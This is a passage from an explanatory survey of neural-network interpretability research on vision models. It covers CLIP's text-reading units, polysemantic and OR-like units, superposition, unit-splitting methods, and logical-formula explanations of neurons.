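*Language-biased image classification* (2022) makes it doubtful that pictures and words share much in CLIP overall. Words printed over pictures disturbed classification, but the size of the effect did not depend on whether the word and picture were related in meaning. The researchers also compared response patterns in the image network and found no common representation for printed words and pictures. Unit 244 is compatible with this result, since a layer can contain a modest number of shared units even when most of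 its response pattern differs between a word and a picture. But the result counts against treating such units as typical of how CLIP handles text.

Much of the later work also tries to separate reading text from recognizing objects. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau showed in 2022 that the two kinds of processing are separable, but did not find the units responsible. In an experiment described in *Dyslexify* (2025), researchers printed a wrong label on each image and trained simple classifiers on CLIP's internal responses. By the final layer, these classifiers identified the printed label more than 99% of the time in every model tested. The attention layers made both the label and the object easier to read out.

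*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports an intervention much like removing the right-facing dog unit. Weakening or removing the attention components most responsible for text significantly improved the classification of objects with misleading labels. One would expect this if written words reach the output by a partly separate route, which can be blocked without blocking the route for pictures. However, the experiment was on transformers, and the same intervention isn't possible inside the convolutional CLIP, which has no attention heads before its final pooling step. Separating the written spider from the photographed one in unit 244 will require tracing the unit's convolutional weights.

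## Units that respond to unrelated things

Unit 244 of CLIP responds to photographs, drawings and printed words that all relate to spiders. In contrast, unit 55 of mixed4e in InceptionV1 (usually written 4e:55) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Any one of these is enough to excite it, so it is as OR-like as the dog-head unit. But it is hard to see how treating a cat and a car as the same thing would help a classifier.

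### Cats and car fronts in one unit

*Feature Visualization* (2017) optimised varied batches of images, as Schubert and colleagues later did for the texture detectors. This produced cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55. For unit 9 of mixed5a, it produced several kinds of ball, which look different but belong together. The paper warns that optimising for variety can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so it also shows photographs that excite the unit.

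Olah and colleagues later argued that 4e:55 does not respond to anything that cats and cars have in common. Its optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". This is a reasonable reading of the images, but it depends on a person's judgement of whether they show a shared feature.

Unit 143 of mixed4a responds mostly to a texture, though it could be mistaken for a "dog OR spoon" detector. Its ordinary optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head. *Feature Visualization* also generated a varied set of images for the unit, and some of them had no eyes. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

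### Three explanations

There are at least three ways to explain a unit like 4e:55. It might detect a hidden feature that cats and cars share, as unit 143 does with dogs and the spoon. It might compute a real OR, which the network uses as an OR. Or it might be a case of superposition, in which the network stores unrelated features in the same unit to save space and separates them again later. The explanations differ in what happens before the unit and after it:

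| Explanation | Connections into the unit | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | the same for cats and cars | use the shared feature |
| Real OR | separate for cats and cars | treat cats and cars alike |
| Superposition | separate for cats and cars | tell them apart with the help of other units |

More than one explanation can apply to the same unit. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Cat faces and cat legs both indicate a cat, so the network may well use the unit as an OR over those two, while also storing car fronts in it.

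Mixed units also make weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later unit could be there because of cats, cars or both.

### The car feature after mixed4c

The best evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 comes from the car feature, which has its own unit in mixed4c but shares several units with dog features in mixed4d.

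The network separates cars from dogs in mixed4c and then mixes them again, so an inability to tell them apart cannot explain the mixed units. Olah and colleagues therefore call such mixtures "in some sense, deliberate", which must mean that training favoured them. They suggest that superposition frees units for more important tasks.

A layer with n units has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has units if each feature has its own direction and the network tolerates a little interference between features.

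The weights show that the car unit excites several dog units. Showing that later layers recover the car feature would require tracing the weights out of mixed4d. Olah and colleagues offer recovery as an explanation but do not report measuring it.

### Recovering three features from two units

A small example shows how recovery could work. Unit P gives 1 for a beagle and 1 for a car, and unit Q gives 1 for a poodle and 1 for a car. If several of these are present, the responses add. The next layer then computes:

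car = ReLU(P + Q − 1)

beagle = ReLU(P − Q)

poodle = ReLU(Q − P)

| Image | P | Q | Car | Beagle | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| beagle and car | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| beagle and poodle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, the next layer recovers it exactly, so two units, P and Q, store three features. P alone looks like "beagle OR car", but the next layer's car detector computes something close to "P AND Q".

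The recovery becomes unreliable when features occur together. A car with a beagle doubles the value for "car". A beagle with a poodle gives the same P and Q as a car, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases using only these two units. But a dog and a car at opposite ends of a photograph interfere only if a later kernel covers both.

The car detector also wrongly gives 1 for a beagle of strength 2, because P = 2 and Q = 0. One more layer could fix this by subtracting the value for "beagle" from P. The result is 0 for the strong beagle and 1 for a car, with or without a beagle next to it. However, the layer would still wrongly detect a car for the two dogs.

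The example also suggests the experiment of removing one of the mixed dog units from mixed4d. If we remove P, a car gives P = 0 and Q = 1, exactly like a poodle. So under superposition, removing the unit might make the network classify some cars as dogs, as well as weakening its response to cars.

Superposition is one explanation for why a unit responds to unrelated things, but a mixed unit does not prove it. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction and points out that features can also be at exact right angles to each other without lining up with individual units.

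For example, suppose units P and Q both output 1 on an empty image. A car raises both by 1, while a dog raises P by 1 and lowers Q by 1. P responds to both cars and dogs, but a later layer can compute (P + Q)/2 − 1 for "car" and (P − Q)/2 for "dog". Both values are correct even when a car and a dog occur together. The mixture saves no space, because it uses two units to store two features.

### Terriers and metal cylinders in AlexNet

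Hamblin and colleagues devised a test for a shared feature that doesn't rely on what people see in the images. If one feature explains a unit's response to two kinds of image, the same connections should produce both responses. If there are two features, it should be possible to keep the connections that produce one response and lose the other response.

They collected the 300 image patches that most strongly activated each convolutional unit in AlexNet, taking at most one patch from any photograph. They then recorded how the unit's whole layer responded to each patch, and clustered these responses to look for units whose patches fell into distinct groups. One such unit was unit 9 of the fifth convolutional layer (conv5:9), which responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

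They applied their pruning method twice, scoring the kernels on terriers in one run and on cylinders in the other. Each time they tried 70 levels of pruning, from keeping 50% of the relevant kernels down to 0.5%, and measured how far the unit's responses moved from their original values. Each subcircuit preserved the response to the group used for scoring even after heavy pruning, while the response to the other group deteriorated earlier.

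Hamblin and colleagues took the most heavily pruned version of each subcircuit that still kept its own group's responses within 15% of the original, then computed the IoU of the kernels in each layer. The two subcircuits appeared to use the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple patterns such as edges, and differed in the later layers. The overlap in the first layer is weak evidence of a shared feature, because edges are useful for detecting almost anything.

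As a control, Hamblin and colleagues divided the images at random, so that each half contained both terriers and cylinders. The subcircuits for these halves overlapped heavily in every layer, and each also preserved the responses to the other half. So the difference between the terrier and cylinder subcircuits is not just an effect of pruning on different photographs. The researchers also separated another unit's response to monkey faces from its response to written text (conv5:161).

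This is good evidence against a shared feature in these two units, though some caution is needed before applying it to others:

- The search favoured units whose patches the rest of the layer already separates. A unit that detects a subtle shared feature may be less likely to pass that filter.

- The network was the version of AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 53.03%, compared with 56.55% for the original, and between 54% and 82% of the kernels remained in each layer after the first. Separate routes may be easier to find in a network with fewer connections.

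- The random split does not show what happens when two groups look different but belong to one category. In the circle unit of the same network, subcircuits for arcs at different rotations barely overlapped, although all the arcs are parts of circles. A stricter control would compare terriers facing left with terriers facing right.

The experiment cannot distinguish a real OR from superposition. Both predict separate connections into conv5:9, and Hamblin and colleagues removed only kernels that come before or lead into that unit. To tell the two apart, one could look for units in later layers that conv5:9 strongly excites and check whether they respond to both terriers and cylinders, as an OR predicts, or to only one of them, as superposition predicts.

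Superposition is the more plausible of the two explanations, given the network's task. A category that combines terriers and metal cylinders is of little use to a classifier that must label terriers, so the network has to separate them before the output. The same argument applies to cats and cars in 4e:55, but not to left-facing and right-facing dogs, which can belong to the same class.

### Splitting units by their inputs

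Hamblin and colleagues had to prune the network separately for each group of images. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, describe a quicker method that splits one unit into several "virtual" units:

1. Collect the 100 images that excite the unit most.

2. For each image, calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributed, using the same response-times-gradient score as Rajaram and colleagues' search for car circuits.

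3. Divide the images into two groups with similar lists of contributions, using k-means clustering. Each group defines one virtual unit.

4. Assign any new image to the virtual unit whose average list is closest to its own.

They applied this method to the layer just before the output in three ResNets trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50, one unit split into separate features for printed letters and orcas, and another into features for hairy dogs and mazes.

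To test how well the method works, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Clustering by contributions gave more distinct groups than clustering by the whole layer's responses, probably because a layer responds to everything in the picture. For example, one unit responds to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's responses to two such pictures can differ a lot just because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat, but the contributions to that unit mostly leave out both objects.

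Using CLIP, Dreyer and colleagues estimate that splitting gives a larger improvement for a few hundred of the 2,048 units in that layer of ResNet-50, and that most units respond to one kind of thing. Yet when they drew five units at random, they judged three polysemantic. Five units are too few to contradict the estimate, but the count clearly depends on the threshold for calling a unit polysemantic.

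CLIP may also separate images that share the feature a unit detects. Unit 271, for example, responds to toy windmills and dog ears, which CLIP puts in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues think the unit detects triangular shapes, which both groups would share.

*PURE* is limited as a test of the three explanations in much the same way as the experiment on conv5:9. It uses only a unit's inputs, and k-means returns two groups whether or not there are two features. A dog-head unit with separate left and right pathways would probably split neatly into two groups, even though the network uses it as an OR.

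### Splitting with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts from the whole layer and looks for feature directions. It approximates the layer's responses at one position as

responses ≈ constant + sum of (feature strength × feature direction)

Training adjusts the directions so that the approximation is close and only a few features are active at a time. A mixed unit then contributes to the directions of several features.

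In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied an autoencoder to unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The unit split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on feature strength. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger.

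This result fits storage better than a feature for both curves together. If the two curves usually appeared together, a stronger penalty should have favoured the double-curve feature, because one combined feature costs less than two separate ones. (For two directions at right angles, each with strength 1, the combined feature has strength √2, or about 1.4, instead of a total of 2.)

Some splits separate related things. Gorton found that unit 376 of mixed3b, one of the boundary units, seems to combine a general boundary feature with one for boundaries that have fur on one side. A network could reasonably use those two as an OR. Gorton presents these cases as examples and does not systematically test how often such splits occur.

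Bozoukov trained autoencoders on layers mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 times as many features as units and only the 32 strongest features active at once. In mixed4b, one feature responds to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both lead to the same mixed4c feature for animal faces, which leads to mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs.

So one union over cases remains after the layers are split into features. We would expect this if the network uses the union as an OR. The double-curve unit, by contrast, split into separate features. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two autoencoders had different sizes and penalties, and a larger dictionary can split features more finely. Bozoukov does not report what happens to the car feature or to 4e:55, which would be the most useful cases to compare.

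*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the same technique to the final feature stage of a ConvNeXt (a newer kind of convolutional network) trained to classify aircraft.

### OR-like units in a code for ANDs

In the earlier example, units P and Q each looked like an OR, but together they identified a car. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) shows that small networks learn codes of this kind when trained on logical formulas. These networks are far simpler than an image classifier, but the researchers know exactly which formula each one should compute.

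One network has 16 binary inputs, 16 hidden units and one output. The inputs form eight pairs, and the output should be true if both inputs of any pair are on, so the formula is an OR of eight ANDs. Training gave each pair a code of several hidden units, and the codes overlap, although the network could have used a separate hidden unit for each pair. For example, the code for inputs 3 and 11 consists of hidden units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15.

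Hidden unit 4 belongs to the codes of four pairs. It responds about as strongly to inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, as it does to a correct pair. Someone who tested it only with one correct pair at a time would miss this and probably describe it as an OR of four ANDs.

In a simplified version, hidden unit 4 has a weight of 1 from each of the eight inputs in its four pairs, and a bias of −1. Any two of those inputs then give a response of 1, so the unit computes "at least two of these eight". Only 4 of the 28 possible pairs are correct.

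The whole code is much more selective. If all the units work in this simplified way, inputs 3 and 11 activate all six units in their code, giving a total of 6. Inputs 3 and 4 activate only hidden units 0 and 4, where their codes overlap, giving a total of 2.

A total of 2 would still make the output true, because the output unit has no bias to set a higher threshold. Other hidden units prevent this error with negative weights to the output. Hidden unit 3, for example, has positive weights from inputs 3 and 4, so it responds to that wrong pair and lowers the output. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs and largely cancel, so it interferes much less with the correct pair.

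The learned biases also match the arithmetic of a single ReLU unit. Adler and colleagues compared formulas made of ANDs with a plain OR of all the inputs, looking only at hidden units with positive weights to the output. Over ten training runs, the average bias was −0.61 for those formulas and 0.008 for the plain OR.

These results show that units can mix features even when there is no shortage of units. Adler and colleagues suspect that this happens because there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to find an overlapping one. If they are right, saving space may not be the only reason for mixed units in a vision model.

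The codes also have limited capacity. In another experiment, where each AND had four inputs, networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden units all began making errors when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden units.

In their task closest to vision, Adler and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of 128 black-or-white pixels contains four consecutive white ones. The network reached 99% accuracy on new examples, and they conclude from its weights that it computes an OR over ANDs of four neighbouring pixels.

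Unlike image classifiers, these networks have a single output. All eight pairs have the same effect on it, so the network only has to reject wrong combinations, not identify which pair was on. An image classifier also has to distinguish a terrier from a metal cylinder, which requires several outputs that use the same mixed units differently. Adler and colleagues describe their work on networks with several outputs as preliminary.

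They also trained a network on the reverse formula, an AND of eight ORs, and expected the hidden units to compute the ORs. Most hidden units instead lowered the output when they detected that both inputs of a pair were off. This is logically equivalent, since "A OR B" is false exactly when A and B are both absent. The network had replaced the formula's ORs with ANDs over absences, like the one in the black-and-white unit of mixed3a.

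## Logical formulas fitted to what units respond to

Adler and colleagues knew which formula each of their networks should compute. Nobody has such a formula for a unit in an ordinary image classifier, but Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the search for the one that best matches a unit's responses. They obtained formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their method uses only the unit's responses to labelled photographs, not the weights.

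### How the search works

The method needs photographs in which people have labelled the pixels. A pixel can carry several labels at once, such as "car" (an object), "wheel" (a part), "black" (a colour) and "street" (a scene, which applies to the whole photograph). For each unit, the search has five steps:

1. Show the network all the photographs and enlarge the unit's grid of responses to the size of the label masks.

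2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's responses exceed. Set the responses above it to 1 and the rest to 0. The result is the unit's mask.

3. Compare the unit's mask with the mask of each label by IoU, counting pixels over all the photographs together.

4. Keep the ten best labels. Join each of them to every other label with OR, AND or AND NOT, compute the IoU of every new formula, and again keep the ten best. This is a beam search: it follows a few promising candidates and drops the others.

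5. Repeat step 4 until the formulas reach a maximum length, counted in labels, and return the best one.

With a maximum length of 1, this is Network Dissection, an earlier method that gives each unit the single label that fits it best.

### Why another OR often raises the score

The IoU is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, and the masks for three labels don't overlap each other. "Skyscraper" covers 200 pixels, 40 of them inside the unit's mask. "Lighthouse" and "water tower" each cover 50 pixels, 10 of them inside the unit's mask.

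| Formula | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| skyscraper | 40 | 260 | 0.15 |
| skyscraper OR lighthouse | 50 | 300 | 0.17 |
| skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower | 60 | 340 | 0.18 |

The score rises at each step, although 80% of the lighthouse pixels lie outside the unit's mask. "Lighthouse" adds 10 to the top of the fraction and 40 to the bottom, and 10/40 is more than the IoU so far. In general, adding a label with OR raises the score whenever

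new pixels inside the mask / new pixels outside the mask > current IoU

At an IoU of 0.059, the average for single labels in the experiment below, a new label needs only about 5.6% of its pixels inside the mask. That is well above the 0.5% expected if the label were scattered at random. But few people would say that a unit detects lighthouses if it stays below its threshold on 94% of lighthouse pixels.

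AND keeps only the pixels that carry both labels, and AND NOT removes pixels that carry the second label, so neither can enlarge a formula's mask. Which operator helps therefore depends partly on how many pixels the labels cover. The unit's mask always covers 0.5% of all pixels. If "skyscraper" covers 0.1% of all pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.2, and the search needs ORs to fill the rest of the unit's mask. If "water" covers 2%, its IoU can't exceed 0.25, and removing the blue water may help. A different threshold could change the operators in the formula even if the unit stayed the same.

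### Formulas for 512 units

Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The labelled photographs came from another dataset, ADE20k, and had 1,105 different labels. The mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one label per unit to 0.099 with up to ten. They tried formulas of up to 30 labels but found diminishing returns after ten.

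They do not report how often each operator appears. Of their eight example formulas with three labels, six use only OR, two use AND NOT, and none joins two labels with a plain AND. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran the same method on a ResNet-18 and report that OR connects most of its formulas.

Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 units and judged 31% to be polysemantic. An example is "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". They found a meaningful combination in the other 88 units, which they sorted into three groups:

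- In 50 units, the labels are related in meaning, as in "sink OR bathtub OR toilet".
- In 28 units, the labelled things look alike but the words are unrelated. They interpret "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails.
- In 10 units, AND NOT narrows a label down, as in "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed".

One of the paper's reviewers asked whether different units end up with the same formula. The authors replied that 42% of the labels were unique to one unit at length 1, compared with 97% of the formulas at length 3 and all of them at length 10, and said this reveals significant specialisation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 1,105 labels and three operators allow about 12 billion three-label formulas, so two units with nearly the same behaviour would often get slightly different ones.

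### Why the scores stay low

Even 0.099 is a low IoU. La Rosa and colleagues found that, on average, a three-label formula from Mu and Andreas's method covered only 15% of the unit's mask (the pixels where it responds strongly), and only 18% of the pixels the formula selected lay inside the mask.

Part of the gap arises because a unit in this layer has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, and enlarging the grid gives smooth blobs that can't follow the outline of a lighthouse. The labels also limit the fit. ADE20k has no label for vertical rails, so a formula can at best list objects that have rails. A low IoU therefore doesn't show that a unit is hard to understand. The curve units of InceptionV1 are among the best-understood units in any network, but they would score poorly on a dataset without a label for curves.

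Mu and Andreas found that units with a higher IoU tend to be active on photographs that the network classifies correctly (a correlation of 0.31). A reviewer asked what it would mean to find no such relationship. Mu and Andreas replied that it might just mean they had chosen the wrong labels, because the list of labels defines what counts as interpretable.

### Editing photographs to test the formulas

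If a formula is right, it should predict how the network reacts to an unusual picture. Mu and Andreas tested this with "copy-paste" examples. The units feed directly into the network's final scores, so each has a known weight to every class. For a class such as "clean room", they chose a unit from those with the largest weights whose formula contained something out of place. They edited a photograph to match or contradict that formula, for instance by pasting in an igloo, and checked whether the prediction changed. They also showed the edited photographs to three other networks trained on the same scenes.

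| Formula of the chosen unit | Before the edit | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | swimming hole | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |
| martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain | corridor | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
| cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | street | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| washer OR laundromat OR viaduct | forest path | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |

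One edit turned the water in the swimming hole image blue, and another added an igloo to the corridor image. All four edits changed the prediction of ResNet-18, the network that the formulas describe. Each of the last three was meant to produce a particular class ("clean room", "fire escape" and "viaduct"), and the other networks predicted the intended class in three of nine cases.

The igloo is the most convincing example. Few people would guess that adding an igloo to an image of a corridor makes ResNet-18 label it a clean room, and the formula led the researchers to try it. The other three networks did not make this mistake, as one would expect if it came from a peculiarity of one ResNet-18 unit. The blue water is harder to interpret because it changed the prediction in all four networks, and three of them don't contain the unit in question. Perhaps grottoes and hot springs have bluer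 water in the training photographs, and many units in each network respond to the difference.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) shows only four edits, chosen by its authors. One NeurIPS reviewer called the examples tantalising but noted the lack of large-scale measurements. Another asked whether the size and position of the pasted object matter. In reply, the authors varied both and found that the model still predicted the original class when the object was too small. Otherwise, the igloo edit was quite reliable and the fire-escape edit less so.

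These tests also measure the predicted class rather than the unit's response. A pasted igloo changes the responses of many units at once, so the new prediction doesn't show that the chosen unit caused it. Recording that unit's response before and after the edit would show whether the formula correctly describes the unit. Repeating the edit with the unit silenced would show whether the unit affects the prediction.

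### From the formula to the wiring

A formula describes where a unit responds strongly, while a circuit describes how weights combine the unit's inputs to produce that response. The same formula can describe units with quite different weights, so "sink OR bathtub OR toilet" does not establish that a unit combines the outputs of three earlier detectors in an OR-like way. Mu and Andreas warn that such explanations cannot "establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions".

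An OR in a formula could reflect a real OR, a shared feature, or superposition. The 28 units whose labels refer to things that look alike but have unrelated names are probably better candidates for a shared feature than for a real OR, even though their formulas contain many ORs.

AND has a different problem. In these formulas it applies to single pixels, so "window AND wheel" selects only pixels labelled both "window" and "wheel", and there are none because the two parts lie side by side. AND does work in "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", one of the most common three-label formulas in the reply to the reviewers, because "bedroom" is a scene label that covers the whole picture, including the bed.

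This makes it impossible for the method to describe a part-based car detector correctly. Suppose a unit responds at the windows and wheels of a car, but only when both are present, with the windows above the wheels. Suppose also that the photographs contain 1,000 window pixels, 400 of them on cars, and 500 wheel pixels, 300 of them on cars, and that every car is upright and shows both parts. The unit's mask then covers 700 pixels:

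| Formula | Pixels selected | Pixels in both masks | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| window AND wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| window OR wheel | 1,500 | 700 | 0.47 |
| (window OR wheel) AND car | 700 | 700 | 1 |

The last formula fits perfectly but is wrong about the mechanism. If a hedge hid the car's wheels in a photograph, the formula would still select the windows, but the unit would not respond. The formula would also select the windows of an upside-down car. The formula closest to what the unit actually requires has an IoU of 0, so the search would never choose it.

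Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work. A later extension adds a connective for nearness, which accepts a label only where another label lies within two cells of it on the unit's grid. This can express "window close to wheel" but not which of them is on top. With labels for whole images, AND could mean that both parts appear somewhere in the picture, but their positions would be lost.

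A formula with AND NOT doesn't show that a unit is inhibited either. A unit with a negative weight from a blue detector would fit "water AND NOT blue". So would a unit with no input from the blue detector, if green and brown water excite it and blue water does not. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter could take a picture that excites the unit and add a patch of blue next to the water. Inhibition would lower the response, provided the patch falls where the weight from the blue detector is negative.

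Finally, the threshold hides how the unit adds up its inputs. Take the two-input unit with a bias of −0.5, which gives 0.5 for one part and 1.5 for both. With whole-image labels, a threshold of 1 leaves only the images with both parts, so the best formula is "A AND B". A threshold of 0.2 also admits the images with one part, and the best formula becomes "A OR B". Neither formula describes the unit's weights, which are the same in both cases. The 0s and 1s exist only in the description. (Forcing a whole network to compute with them is a separate experiment.)

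### Formulas for weaker responses

The top 0.5% is a small part of what a unit does. La Rosa and colleagues grouped each unit's non-zero responses into five ranges with k-means clustering, and searched for a separate three-label formula for each range. For a ResNet-18, they report these averages, along with the share of ranges that received what they call an unspecialised formula:

| Range of responses | Mean IoU | Unspecialised |
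|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

For comparison, Network Dissection scored 0.05 and the method of Mu and Andreas scored 0.08 in the same study.

The unspecialised formulas are mostly lists of colours and very general labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recur across many units. La Rosa and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks and got formulas of this kind in every range. The highest-scoring formulas therefore reveal nothing about what the network has learned. Common colours and the weakest range of responses both cover many pixels, which is enough to make them overlap considerably. The researchers therefore recommend using several measures together, and note that longer formulas can also raise the IoU artificially.

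The stronger ranges are more informative. In many units, weak responses correspond to general things such as buildings or sky, and strong ones to more specific objects. Unit 455, for instance, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its response grows. Unit 368, by contrast, responds to a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand, they found that about 85% had some unrelated labels across the five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the strongest responses alone. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because five formulas give a unit more chances to look polysemantic than one, and the weakest range usually has an uninformative formula. The researchers also warn that these judgements are subjective.

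Fitting a formula to each range of responses separately can produce logic that the unit doesn't contain. The two-input unit with a bias of −0.5 gives responses between 0.2 and 1 only when exactly one part is present, so XOR best describes that range, and AND best describes the range above it. But the unit only adds its inputs and applies a ReLU.

For one of their measures, they do alter the image, blanking out everything that the formula does not select. They then run the network on what is left and compare the unit's responses with its original ones by cosine similarity, using only places where the original response fell within the chosen range. For the formulas from Mu and Andreas's method, the average similarity was 0.57, so the surroundings that the formula omits usually matter as well. But cosine similarity compares patterns and ignores their overall size. If every response fell by half,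 the score would still be 1, so this measure cannot establish whether the selected pixels are enough for a full response.

### An exhaustive search

A reviewer of the original paper worried that beam search might miss better formulas. The authors agreed that it only approximates a complete search, which they considered intractable.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a complete search for formulas of up to three labels. For every partial formula, the program calculates an upper limit on the IoU its extensions could reach. It explores the partial formulas with the highest limits first and discards those whose limit is lower than a score another formula is certain to reach. When none are left, the best formula found is optimal for that list of labels and those three operators, provided that each label appears only once and the formula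 grows by one label at a time. On the largest set of labels, this took about 1.6 hours per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

Beam search missed the best formula for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The slides for *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* give 26% for EfficientViT. But beam search was not the main reason for the low scores. Among the units where the two searches gave different results, the optimal search raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161.

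Formulas with similar scores can imply different logic. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink" with an IoU of 0.040. Under the first formula, only white sinks excite the unit, which makes it look AND-like for sinks, but under the second, any sink does.

Sometimes the score can't distinguish between two formulas. Beam search described another unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The complete search found "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU. The formulas differ only on ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset has no photographs of those. La Rosa and Gilpin call that part of the first formula "unverified". A better search couldn't decide between the two formulas, which would take an edited photograph.

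### Labels from a segmentation model

The reviewers also objected that the method needs labels made by hand. The authors replied that a segmentation network, which assigns a label to each pixel, could supply them instead. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, did this with a model that accepts any list of words and marks where each one applies.

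They compared the two kinds of label on the 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, again with five ranges of responses. In the strongest range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human labels, so automatic labelling did not lower the fit. But the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their labels in that range, so two formulas can fit a unit about equally well and still name different things. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "video player" in place of "CD player". Others arose where neither version had a suitable label for what the unit responds to, and the two formulas used different substitutes.

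Their second test shows that a formula can badly mislead when the labelled photographs don't suit the network. They studied 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 trained to classify birds, using human labels from ADE20k, a dataset of photographs of ordinary scenes. Some of the best-fitting labels in the strongest range were "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, though the bird dataset contains neither. An IoU of 0.328 is several times the average for a scene classifier, so the unit probably does respond to pool tables, perhaps because green cloth looks like grass or leaves. The formula accurately describes the unit's responses to those photographs but doesn't help explain how the network recognises birds.

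Formulas fitted using the bird photographs themselves, with labels for species, colours and body parts, had a mean IoU of 0.077 in the strongest range, compared with 0.052 for the ADE20k formulas. In a study, 100 participants rated how many of the labels in a formula were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average was 4.30 for the new formulas and 1.51 for the ADE20k ones.

The list of words is easy to extend. For a unit whose formula consisted of words for brand names, La Rosa and Gilpin suspected that it really responded to shops and shop windows, which ADE20k does not label. They added these words, repeated the search, and obtained a formula with a higher IoU. Adding "vertical rails" to the list could similarly test the supposed rail detector, by showing whether the new term replaces "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". La Rosa and Gilpin caution that segmentation models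 still need to improve at marking patterns, so it may be easier to draw vertical bars on a blank background and record how the unit responds.

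## What AND and OR leave out: position and strength

A formula such as "window AND wheel" records whether each part is present, but not where it is or how strong the response to it is. Researchers have removed strength or position information from the responses of whole networks and measured the loss in accuracy. These experiments mostly test the final classification, so they show which information the task requires but are only indirect evidence about a single unit.

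### Replacing responses with on and off

The oldest of these experiments used AlexNet, then about two years old. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, took the responses of one layer and trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum for each class, to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. They repeated this with three altered versions of the responses:

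- On/off: every response above zero becomes 1.
- Shuffled: the responses move to random positions, in a new order for each photograph. The responses of all units at one position move together.
- Pooled: only the largest response of each unit, anywhere in the photograph, remains.

The scores are mean average precision. A score of 100 means the classifier ranks every photograph with the object above every photograph without it.

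| Layer | Original | On/off | Shuffled | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| conv-2 | 45.3 | 43.0 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| conv-3 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| conv-4 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| conv-5 | 65.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| fc-7 (no positions) | 74.1 | 73.7 | – | – |

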